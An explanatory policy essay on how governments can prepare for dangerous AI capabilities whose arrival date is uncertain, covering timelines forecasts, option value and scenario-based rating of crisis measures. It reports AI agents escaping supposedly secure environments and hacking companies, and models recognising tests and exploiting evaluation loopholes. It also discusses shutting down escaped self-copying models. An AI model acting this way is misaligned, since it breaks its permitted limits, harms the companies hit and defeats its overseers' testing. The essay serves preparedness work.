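# No-regret measures and shelf-ready policies for AI capabilities whose arrival date is uncertain

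## What has to be prepared for, and why its date is unknown

No-regret measures and shelf-ready policies let a government prepare for an event without knowing when it will happen. A no-regret measure helps in nearly every plausible future and does little harm in the rest ("low-regret" is often more accurate). A shelf-ready policy is a law, agreement or plan that officials complete in advance, leaving only the decision to activate it. Flood engineers, financial supervisors and defence planners have used both for years. People in AI policy have borrowed them because AI systems may soon be able to do particular dangerous things, and informed people disagree by decades about when.

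### Dangerous capabilities and how testers find them

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would make large-scale harm possible, whether or not anyone has used it that way yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a team of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers the three most common examples, including cyber attacks and biological weapons. The evidence is firmest for cyber attacks. Models find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For biological weapons, the worry is that a model could give a novice the laboratory knowledge that only experts have now. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out in their own tests.

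Loss of control, the third example, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. On evidence up to December 2025, the report concluded that existing systems could not do this. By the following summer, incidents closer to it had been recorded. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, including, in July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Such an escape falls well short of loss of control as the report defines it, but it is one of the steps towards it.

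Developers and governments look for such capabilities with evaluations, which are tests that set a model a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, under controlled conditions. They usually test hacking on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. The British government's AI Security Institute describes two cyber ranges in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The easier one, "The Last Ones", imitates a small and weakly defended company network, and a model first completed it in April 2026. "Zero Energy" has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it, but two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it on every run they completed. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra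 took just over five hours without human help, and that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The result therefore measures what the models can do, which is appropriate for judging whether a danger exists. It does not show what a member of the public could get the released product to do.

Biology is harder to test because testers cannot responsibly make a weapon to see whether a model helps. Instead, they compare models with people. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts on some of its chemistry and biology tasks. It remains hard to say how much that knowledge would help a would-be attacker, who would still need materials, equipment and practice.

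Evaluations are also more likely to miss a capability than to report one that a model lacks. A model that breaks into Zero Energy can break into similar networks, but one that fails may lack the ability, may not have been tested well enough to reveal it, or may have recognised the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and any plan that waits for a test to detect one may act too late.

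### What the forecasts measure

Most published forecasts are about general milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. Forecasters define AGI in very different ways.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", gives some of the earliest dates. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Some individuals go further. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026)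 reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could potentially take over within six to twelve months, and that many people are sceptical.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when a commercially available system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

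Those years depend on an assumption that summaries tend to omit. The institute asked when the system would arrive if most of the panel came to agree before 2100 that it existed, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Without this assumption, the probability of arrival reaches 50% later, when the conditional forecast reaches about 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because medians from different questions do not strictly multiply.

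Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. An automated researcher inside one company need not have a price or be competent in accountancy. Changing the definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 poll in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Timing explains some of the rest, since the institute's panel answered half a year before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions, and better wording will not resolve that disagreement.

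None of these milestones is itself a dangerous capability. AI abilities are uneven, and a system can be very good at breaking into computer networks long before it could replace a 90th-percentile professional in every office job. Much of the cyber attack capability that planners had in mind already exists. A government that reads "2050" as the date by which it needs defences is mistaking a labour market forecast for a security forecast.

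The forecasts are also unstable, as the AI Futures Project's published revisions show. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, a shift of more than a year in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

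Less than three months later, they revised their dates sharply. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the new dates may move again, in either direction.

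In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. This is a reason to take early dates seriously, but a weaker reason to adopt any particular one, because skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting when AI will cross a threshold it has not yet reached.

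### Why a single date makes a poor plan

Suppose a ministry schedules its safeguards to be ready in the median arrival year from a forecast it trusts. Even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, the safeguards will be late about half the time, because a capability is as likely to arrive before the median date as after it.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues more broadly against planning around a single date. Its main example is an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. A law timed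 for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 28% chance of coming too late and a 37% chance of coming at least one term early. Ord's own forecast, for AI powerful enough to transform the world, is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

Ord observes that most people hear "four years" as "between three and five". When the named year passes without the event, they dismiss the forecaster and often the warning too. Ministers may instead treat the uncertainty as permission to pick whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. Governments also can't wait for the experts to agree, because they probably won't until the events are imminent, and by then only crude responses will be left.

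The November revision supersedes Kokotajlo's figures, but it weakens the argument less than one might expect. A 35–65% chance before 2028 leaves 35–65% for later dates, so even on the forecasts of those who expect early arrival, a sensible plan has to cover both. The consequences of delay have changed, however. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines much institutional preparation would not be ready in time, and they take this as a reason to begin at once with whatever can be done quickly.

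### Two styles of planning

Governments usually plan for disasters by estimating how likely and how harmful each one is, ranking them, and preparing for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "predict-then-act". It works tolerably well for hazards with a long record, but its failures can be serious. An influenza pandemic headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the country had correctly predicted a pandemic, but it had not prepared for the spread by people without symptoms that defined COVID-19. The method is less suited to AI. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead or below a minimum likelihood, so a danger with no agreed date or probability can drop out of the ranking.

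Specialists use the term "deep uncertainty" for when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible futures, or on what those futures are. A style of planning called "monitor-and-adapt" developed in response in the 2000s. Planners collect a wide range of scenarios and ask what the state would have to be able to do in each. They favour abilities that help in many scenarios (there are methods for rating this) or that protect against the worst ones at low cost, and they revisit the plan when agreed indicators change.

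Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and whether any official has the legal power to have the machines shut down, all without knowing what year this might happen. If no official has that power, they have found a gap that is the same whether the capability arrives in 2027 or 2045.

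Forecasts still have a role, though a smaller one. Sarma and colleagues would treat them as defence planners treat contingencies. An attack on Taiwan, for example, warrants a detailed plan even if its probability is low and disputed. They also match the timing of a policy to the kind of evidence it needs. Help for displaced workers can begin once effects are observed in the labour market, provided the systems to deliver it are already in place. Security measures have to begin earlier, when a capability is first demonstrated, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists.

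Monitoring works only if somebody notices the change in time to act on it.

### The vocabulary of timing, and four kinds of preparation

Lead time is the time from the decision to take a measure until the measure has its effect. Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a dangerous capability and the harm it could do. When the lead time is longer than the warning time, a government that waits for the sign will be too late, even if it decides at once. The institute reported the first success on one cyber range, The Last Ones, about eight months before it reported that two models had beaten another, Zero Energy. Few legislatures could pass a statute, staff an agency and issue rules in that time.

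A signpost is an indicator that officials watch over time to see which future is arriving, such as the results on a series of cyber ranges. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a prepared action when met. Several AI developers have adopted triggers in the form of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific measure if a specific capability is found.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the few developers who first have it to anyone who wants it. It happens partly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and no developer can recall. The AI Security Institute's trends report puts openly available models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Defences built during this time have to deal with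 only a small number of identifiable developers.

The kinds of preparation differ mainly in how they deal with lead time. No-regret measures start now, because starting early does little harm: a public body with the expertise to evaluate AI systems is useful whether a dangerous model arrives in 2027 or 2050. The slow work on a shelf-ready policy is done beforehand. For example, a parliamentary committee settles the full text of a bill requiring developers to submit models for testing, and leaves only the vote. A standing emergency authority is a legal power, granted in advance, that an official may use when defined emergency conditions are met, for instance to order a cloud company to switch off the machines running an escaped model.

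Reversible measures take effect early, on incomplete evidence, and their makers can undo them without much trouble or expense if the danger turns out to be smaller or further off. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that the developer Anthropic recently proposed such a measure, asking the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors.

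## Choosing between regulating now, preparing and waiting

A government that doesn't know when a dangerous capability will arrive can regulate developers strictly now, build up its ability to regulate later, or leave the industry alone until there is something definite to respond to. Each option has serious advocates, and much of their disagreement is about which mistakes a government could correct afterwards.

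### The main positions

"Permissionless innovation" is the view that people should be free to build and release new technology without asking first, while the state deals with harms through existing law and voluntary standards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is a leading advocate of this view in AI policy. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, urged Congress to act promptly on a national AI framework and to stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. According to a summary by the R Street Institute, the framework would above all bar states from regulating frontier AI companies and models. R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* adds the practical reason that compliance costs accumulate and burden small start-ups and open-source projects most.

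This view has some historical support. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject it for advanced AI, but they accept that overregulation arguably held back nuclear power and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. They also point out that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI's military importance comes anywhere close to that of nuclear weapons, governments will regulate it, whether or not they know how to do it well.

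Supporters of precautionary regulation would put the burden of proof on developers. In the strictest version, a company must show that a system is safe before building it. The European Union uses a milder version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. Advocates of anticipatory regulation think regulators can foresee enough to write good rules in advance, and they need not assume that new technology is harmful. Both approaches can prevent a harm instead of punishing it, which matters a great deal if the harm is a catastrophe.

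Their weakness is that they require knowledge governments often lack. Winter and Bullock give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law about home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare, also discusses the risk that European regulators will adopt rules without the expertise to enforce them.

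Some scholars defend precaution by arguing that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as human extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that restrictions in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states. If the stakes are infinite on both sides, a government cannot use this argument to choose between them.

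"Radical optionality" is Winter and Bullock's own proposal. Governments would hold back from strict rules in the short term and use the time to build the capacity to regulate: information from developers, protection for whistleblowers, skilled testers, better security against theft of models, and many more technical staff. The case depends on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
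2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Someone who is sure that transformative AI is many decades away has little reason to hurry, and someone who thinks its dangers are already well understood has little reason to delay strict rules. The choice between preparing and waiting depends mostly on how quickly a state can assemble a competent regulator. If it took only a month, the state could wait until the danger was apparent, but the available evidence suggests that it takes longer. Private employers sometimes pay AI specialists orders of magnitude more than governments do, federal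 hiring is slow, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists have worked out when it is better to delay a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied choices such as whether to develop wild land before anyone knows what it is worth undeveloped. Preserved land can still be developed later, but development is permanent. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value and many economists now call option value.

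The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest. Keeping it permanently is worth 320 if its ecological value turns out to be high and 60 if low, while keeping it for now and clearing it later yields 140 either way. Suppose that high and low are equally likely. An owner who waits to find out will keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, for an average of (320 + 140) / 2 = 230. An owner who has to decide the forest's future today would do best to preserve it permanently, for an average of (320 + 60) / 2 = 190. The option value is the difference, 40. Clearing the forest at once is therefore worthwhile only if it yields more than 230, whereas a conventional calculation would set the threshold at 190.

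Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Write B₀ for the future benefit of leaving the land alone, B₁ for the future benefit of developing it, and E for an average over everything that might turn out to be true:

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the result of choosing now, based only on averages. The difference is never negative, because the person choosing can always ignore what they learned.

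Waiting has option value only when there is uncertainty, a step that is hard to undo, and a chance to learn by waiting. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will never be resolved. The size of the option value varies a good deal. A study of Costa Rican forests found that it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people's reluctance to commit before learning more came to over 75% of what they would pay.

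*Regulatory real options*, from the CGO, an American policy research centre, treats a regulation as an investment that is difficult to reverse, because governments rarely repeal rules. Issuing one gives up an option that waiting would keep. Opponents of early AI regulation can use this argument, but some harms from AI, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model, are just as hard to reverse. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where a government cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions and cannot undo the warming if it spends nothing.

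Option value therefore favours steps that leave both kinds of mistake correctable, such as hiring testers or passing rules that expire unless legislators renew them, but it doesn't settle on its own whether to regulate or wait. It also counts against part of Thierer's programme, because a federal ban on state regulation is hard to reverse. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the provision because Congress passes so few laws that it would probably neither repeal the provision nor replace the state rules with a federal framework.

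Waiting for more evidence is also less valuable if that evidence will be poor. Because models can recognise when they are being tested, a government may learn less than it expects from another year of reassuring results.

### Problems that later AI cannot take over

A more ambitious argument for waiting is that if AI systems far more intelligent than people arrive soon and reliably do what their makers intend, they could solve most other problems better than we can. On this view, there is little point in preparing for anything except making such systems safe.

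*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts part of the argument for waiting. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand now has limited value. But other problems will arrive before the AI that could help with them. For example, people could use systems of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. Once they controlled the more capable systems that followed, nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance of power.

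Some opportunities also close early. Countries are already settling norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms may shape how many drones they build later. Negotiating treaties, training officials and replacing office-holders all take years, and better AI would not necessarily make any of them much faster. For example, a key US Food and Drug Administration meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a notice period that faster science would not have shortened.

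Agreements to share power have to come early for a different reason. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% share of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. They can make that deal only while neither knows who will win, because afterwards the winner has no reason to agree.

These arguments are plausible, but nobody can check them against a past intelligence explosion. A government can still use them to sort its tasks. It can postpone work that AI will later do better and that loses little by waiting, such as most technical research on weapons that are still a long way off. It should start now on whatever depends on elections, negotiations, recruitment or statutory procedure.

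### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice between waiting, regulating and preparing depends on the chance of danger and on how reliably a government acts.

Suppose a dangerous capability has a 0.2 chance of arriving, and society would lose 100 if it arrived and nobody had acted. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × 100 = 20.

A strict rule costs 10 whether or not the danger arrives, for instance by delaying useful products. If the danger arrives, the rule cuts the loss from 100 to 20. Its expected cost is 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14, which is lower than that of waiting.

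Preparation costs 1 and cuts the loss to 30, but only if the government triggers its prepared measures on time. Call the probability of that q. If the government is late, it suffers the full loss of 100. The expected cost of preparation is

1 + 0.2 × [30q + 100(1 − q)] = 21 − 14q

Preparation beats waiting if 21 − 14q is less than 20, so q has to exceed about 0.07. Preparing takes so little that even a plan that works one time in ten is better than no plan. Preparation beats the strict rule only if 21 − 14q is less than 14, so q has to exceed 0.5. It therefore justifies postponing strict rules only if the government is more likely than not to act on time.

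The table varies the chance of danger and leaves the other numbers alone.

| Chance of danger | Cost of waiting | Cost of strict rule | Cost of preparation | q needed to beat waiting | q needed to beat strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.2 | 2 − 0.7q | impossible | any |
| 0.05 | 5 | 11 | 6 − 3.5q | above 0.29 | any |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 11 − 7q | above 0.14 | any |
| 0.2 | 20 | 14 | 21 − 14q | above 0.07 | above 0.5 |
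| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 51 − 35q | above 0.03 | above 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 28 | 91 − 63q | above 0.02 | impossible |

When the chance of danger is 0.01, even preparation isn't worth its cost of 1. At 0.05 or 0.1, the strict rule has the highest cost, and Thierer's objection to it is correct on these numbers. As danger becomes more likely, the strict rule's fixed cost matters less and a late response matters more, so preparation has to be more reliable to do as well as the strict rule. At 0.9 or above, preparation does no better than the strict rule, even with a perfect trigger.

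People who disagree about the chance of danger can still agree on preparation, within limits that depend on q. If q is 0.9, preparation has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.02 and 0.53, a range that includes many sceptics and pessimists. If q is 0.5, the range narrows to between about 0.03 and 0.2. If q is below about 0.11, preparation never has the lowest expected loss of the three options.

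So a government that wants to avoid premature rules has a strong reason to raise q, which depends mainly on whether its trigger leaves enough time to act.

### Whether almost any expense is justified

Winter and Bullock call their proposal radical because they would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They would accept a measure with a 95% chance of being a complete waste because, in their view, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would repay the cost a thousand times over.

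Whether a programme repays its cost a thousandfold on average depends on how large its positive effect is. A $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of success would do so only if success were worth $20 trillion. A programme can be well worth having even if success is worth far less.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats its title question as an ordinary economics problem. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. In the baseline case, Jones assumes that AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year,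 even if future generations are given no weight.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model ten million times with different ones. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. In 33% of runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Making spending five times less effective than in the baseline also reduces the optimum to zero.

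Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on prevention than governments now do. From published estimates, which are largely matters of judgement, they put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster at about 1% over the next decade. The analysis doesn't support extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. They consider demanding such sacrifices democratically unacceptable, because most people care only to a limited extent whether future generations exist.

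"Almost unlimited" is therefore too strong as a principle, although the financial limit is a long way off. One per cent of US GDP is close to $300 billion a year, far more than anyone could sensibly spend on testing and hiring alone. Skilled staff and political capital will run short much sooner. Higher budgets do not quickly create people who can test frontier models, and a Congress that passes 27 laws in a year has little room for several contested AI bills. Jones's figures also do not transfer directly to government capacity, because a testing institute reduces risk only if somebody acts on its results. Money spent on it is therefore ineffective when q is low.

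### Misuse, political will and the interests of industry

Critics worry that officials who acquire the means to regulate will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously and cite the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI developer Anthropic. In their view, the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against a domestic company that had taken a lawful position in a contract negotiation. They leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. They also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders, and rely on elected bodies to supervise the regulators. In a later article, Bullock (2026) still could not promise that nobody would abuse the new authorities.

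The reply is convincing for safety testers, who have little power to harm anyone. It is less convincing for the supervision of agencies, because in the United States the White House would do part of the supervising and could itself be the source of the abuse. A reader of Bullock's article noted that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an expert staff there that outlasts an administration. Safety testers also do little to prepare a government that lacks the power to stop a dangerous model.

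In the invented example, a risk of misuse raises the expected cost of preparation. If that cost rises from 1 to 5, preparation beats waiting only when q exceeds 0.36, and it beats the strict rule only when q exceeds 0.79.

The political will to act may also be missing when it is needed. Winter and Bullock expect that a regulatory response could become "politically inevitable" once dire risks are plain to see. But their examples suggest that institutions often recognize major developments late. Early in 2020, epidemiologists dismissed Covid-19 as less prevalent than flu, and the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. Even mild measures struggle in Congress, which has treated a bipartisan bill for federal AI evaluations as a gesture. The most promising answer is to pass conditional rules in advance that come into force when a stated event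 occurs. Legislators would then have to find the political will now rather than in the middle of a crisis.

Winter and Bullock also argue that supporters of stricter regulation should back their programme because it can pass. California and New York had already adopted transparency laws by April 2026, while Winter and Bullock saw no realistic chance of a moratorium on building data centres in the near future. This is a reasonable argument for supporting what can pass now, but judgements of what is realistic can quickly become outdated. Within months, Anthropic was asking Congress to consider its proposed waiting period.

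The programme is also convenient for AI companies because it postpones the rules that would cost them most, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have supported a larger government role in testing. Asked about this concern in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, Bullock answered that companies and the public both gain from a competent regulator. If the public suddenly demands regulation, an official who understands the technology can respond with a narrow rule, while one who doesn't may impose a crude one. Winter and Bullock add that voluntary standards cannot replace the state, because a group of companies has no legal power over a member that stops complying.

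Companies might sincerely support the programme for those reasons, but they still have a conflict of interest, which is strongest over the trigger. A company can welcome government testers and still lobby against any condition that would later bind it. If that lobbying succeeds, the public gets preparation with a low q, which is worse than a strict rule from the start in the example with a 0.2 chance of danger. A company's support is worth much more if it also accepts a binding trigger.

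## Testing whether a measure is useful in every plausible future

A government choosing what to prepare will find that supporters of almost every AI policy say theirs will be useful whatever happens. Sarma and colleagues list four investments they consider worthwhile whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends in capabilities, and forums for international coordination. The value of other measures depends on the date. For instance, aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI arrives early.

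The list is plausible, but Sarma and colleagues reached it by judgement. To test measures, planners build a varied set of scenarios, list the candidate measures, rate each one in each scenario, and apply a decision rule to the ratings.

### Robust decision making

The steps come from robust decision making, which Lempert (2019) presents in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* as a way to make better decisions without better predictions. Analysts use a computer to simulate a proposed plan in many plausible futures and identify what the failures have in common. They then work with stakeholders to revise the plan and test it again.

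Suppose a government plans to repair critical software before a new hacking ability spreads to openly available models. Repairs might take three to nine months, and the ability might take four to eight months to spread. Counting in whole months gives 35 combinations, and the plan fails in the 15 where repairs take longer than the spread. Analysts can see that slow repairs cause the failures without estimating how likely each combination is. They can also see that hiring enough engineers to finish within five months would reduce the possible combinations to 15, only one of which is a failure.

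*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends testing whether AI developers' safety policies would be useful in every plausible future. Plans built on contested forecasts tend to fail because the parties either cannot agree on the assumptions or trust them too much. Developers' current policies are good at controlling a single company's decision to release a model but adapt poorly to changes outside the company.

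In the software example, a computer only has to compare two numbers, but it is harder to calculate how a government would cope with an escaped model. In their study of AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues keep the principles of robust decision making but have people rate each measure in each scenario.

### Building the scenarios and listing the measures

Mengesha and colleagues covered four classes of threat. For each class, they fixed three axes in advance, each with two possible values, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

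| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI is concentrated or widespread | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | The user is authorised or not | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biology | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | The user is authorised or not | Access is concentrated or widespread |
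| Cyber | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | Access is concentrated or widespread | AI acts alone or a human approves |

The axes make planners consider cases they would otherwise overlook. Most people asked to imagine a biological disaster think of a deliberate attack by a small group, but the grid also includes an accident among authorised users of a widely available tool. When several scenarios fitted one combination, Mengesha and colleagues preferred the more severe. They did not fill all 32 places. The paper gives the size of the library as 28 scenarios in one passage and 29 in another.

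None of the axes is the date of arrival. A government that mainly wants to know whether a measure is useful in both 2027 and 2045 would have to add a date axis, which would double the number of scenarios.

The candidate measures are things a government might need to be able to do in a crisis. Each pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment", which means cutting off a model already in use. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 of these measures and do not claim the list is complete.

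### Rating a measure in a scenario

Raters answer three yes-or-no questions, or gates, and give two scores from 1 to 3:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this measure? If not, the raters leave the rest blank.
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise the measure in time, without specific preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?
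- **Effectiveness:** the scale runs from 1, for no noticeable difference, to 3, for changing the course of the crisis.
- **Side effects:** a 1 means that the measure costs only money and effort. A 3 means harm that lasts for years after the measure ends, or that falls on people who had little exposure to the risk.

Raters write down their reasons before choosing a score. They must also decide when the government acts in the scenario, because the same measure can be decisive on one day and useless a few days later.

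An invented timeline shows how this works for shutting down an escaped model. On Monday the model copies itself onto rented computers and nobody notices, so no government would know to act. On Wednesday a cloud company reports strange activity but cannot tell which machines are responsible. It finds them on Thursday, the first day when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and a shutdown order could reach the right machines. Raters therefore judge effectiveness, necessity and side effects as if the shutdown happened on Thursday. By Saturday the model has spread to other countries and a shutdown would achieve much less, so the measure counts as deployable only if an unprepared government could carry out the shutdown by Friday.

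Planners then apply a decision rule. For "no-regret" measures, Mengesha and colleagues use a simple count:

no-regret score = number of scenarios in which the measure applies, effectiveness is at least 2, and side effects are at most 2

The stated rule is to find measures that are useful whatever future arrives and never backfire, but the count is less demanding. Suppose one measure passes in 20 scenarios and is harmless in the rest, while another passes in 22 and backfires with severe side effects in the other six. The second gets the higher score. Planners should therefore report the number of severe ratings next to the score. They should also report the price, because a measure whose only drawback is its price gets the best possible rating for side effects, however expensive it is.

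### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method on only 13 of the 65 measures, rating each no more than twice. Institutional mobilisation, which roughly means getting the responsible bodies to work on the crisis, and joint international action ranked highest. They also led under most other decision rules, including one that allowed no side effects beyond money and effort and one that counted only measures without a substitute.

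Counting only decisive measures, those with an effectiveness of 3, changed the order. Institutional mobilisation was decisive in 4% of scenarios (one of 28), while containing a deployed model was decisive in 32% (nine of 28), the highest share of any measure. Coordination helps a little in almost every crisis but rarely settles one, so a government that funded only the top of the no-regret list could be well coordinated but have no way to switch a model off.

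Scoring measures one at a time can also mislead when they work only as a set. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 measures were indispensable, so a government with 11 of them might be barely better off than one with none. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable measures. Existing institutions could also improvise more of the response in biological scenarios, where 38% of the needed measures required advance preparation, compared with 36% for cyber attacks and 62% for loss of control.

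This evidence suggests that Mengesha and colleagues would start with two steps that cost almost nothing. A government can decide now which institution leads in each kind of crisis, and check which contacts it already has among AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, officials built such networks during the crisis, when they already needed them.

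Mengesha and colleagues say their ranking is tentative, and they are right to. They did the rating themselves. No state has contained an escaped frontier model, so a score for how well that would work is an informed guess. Another team would have chosen different axes and found different scenarios. Filling in the whole grid would take 1,820 assessments (65 × 28), each with up to five ratings, even without second opinions.

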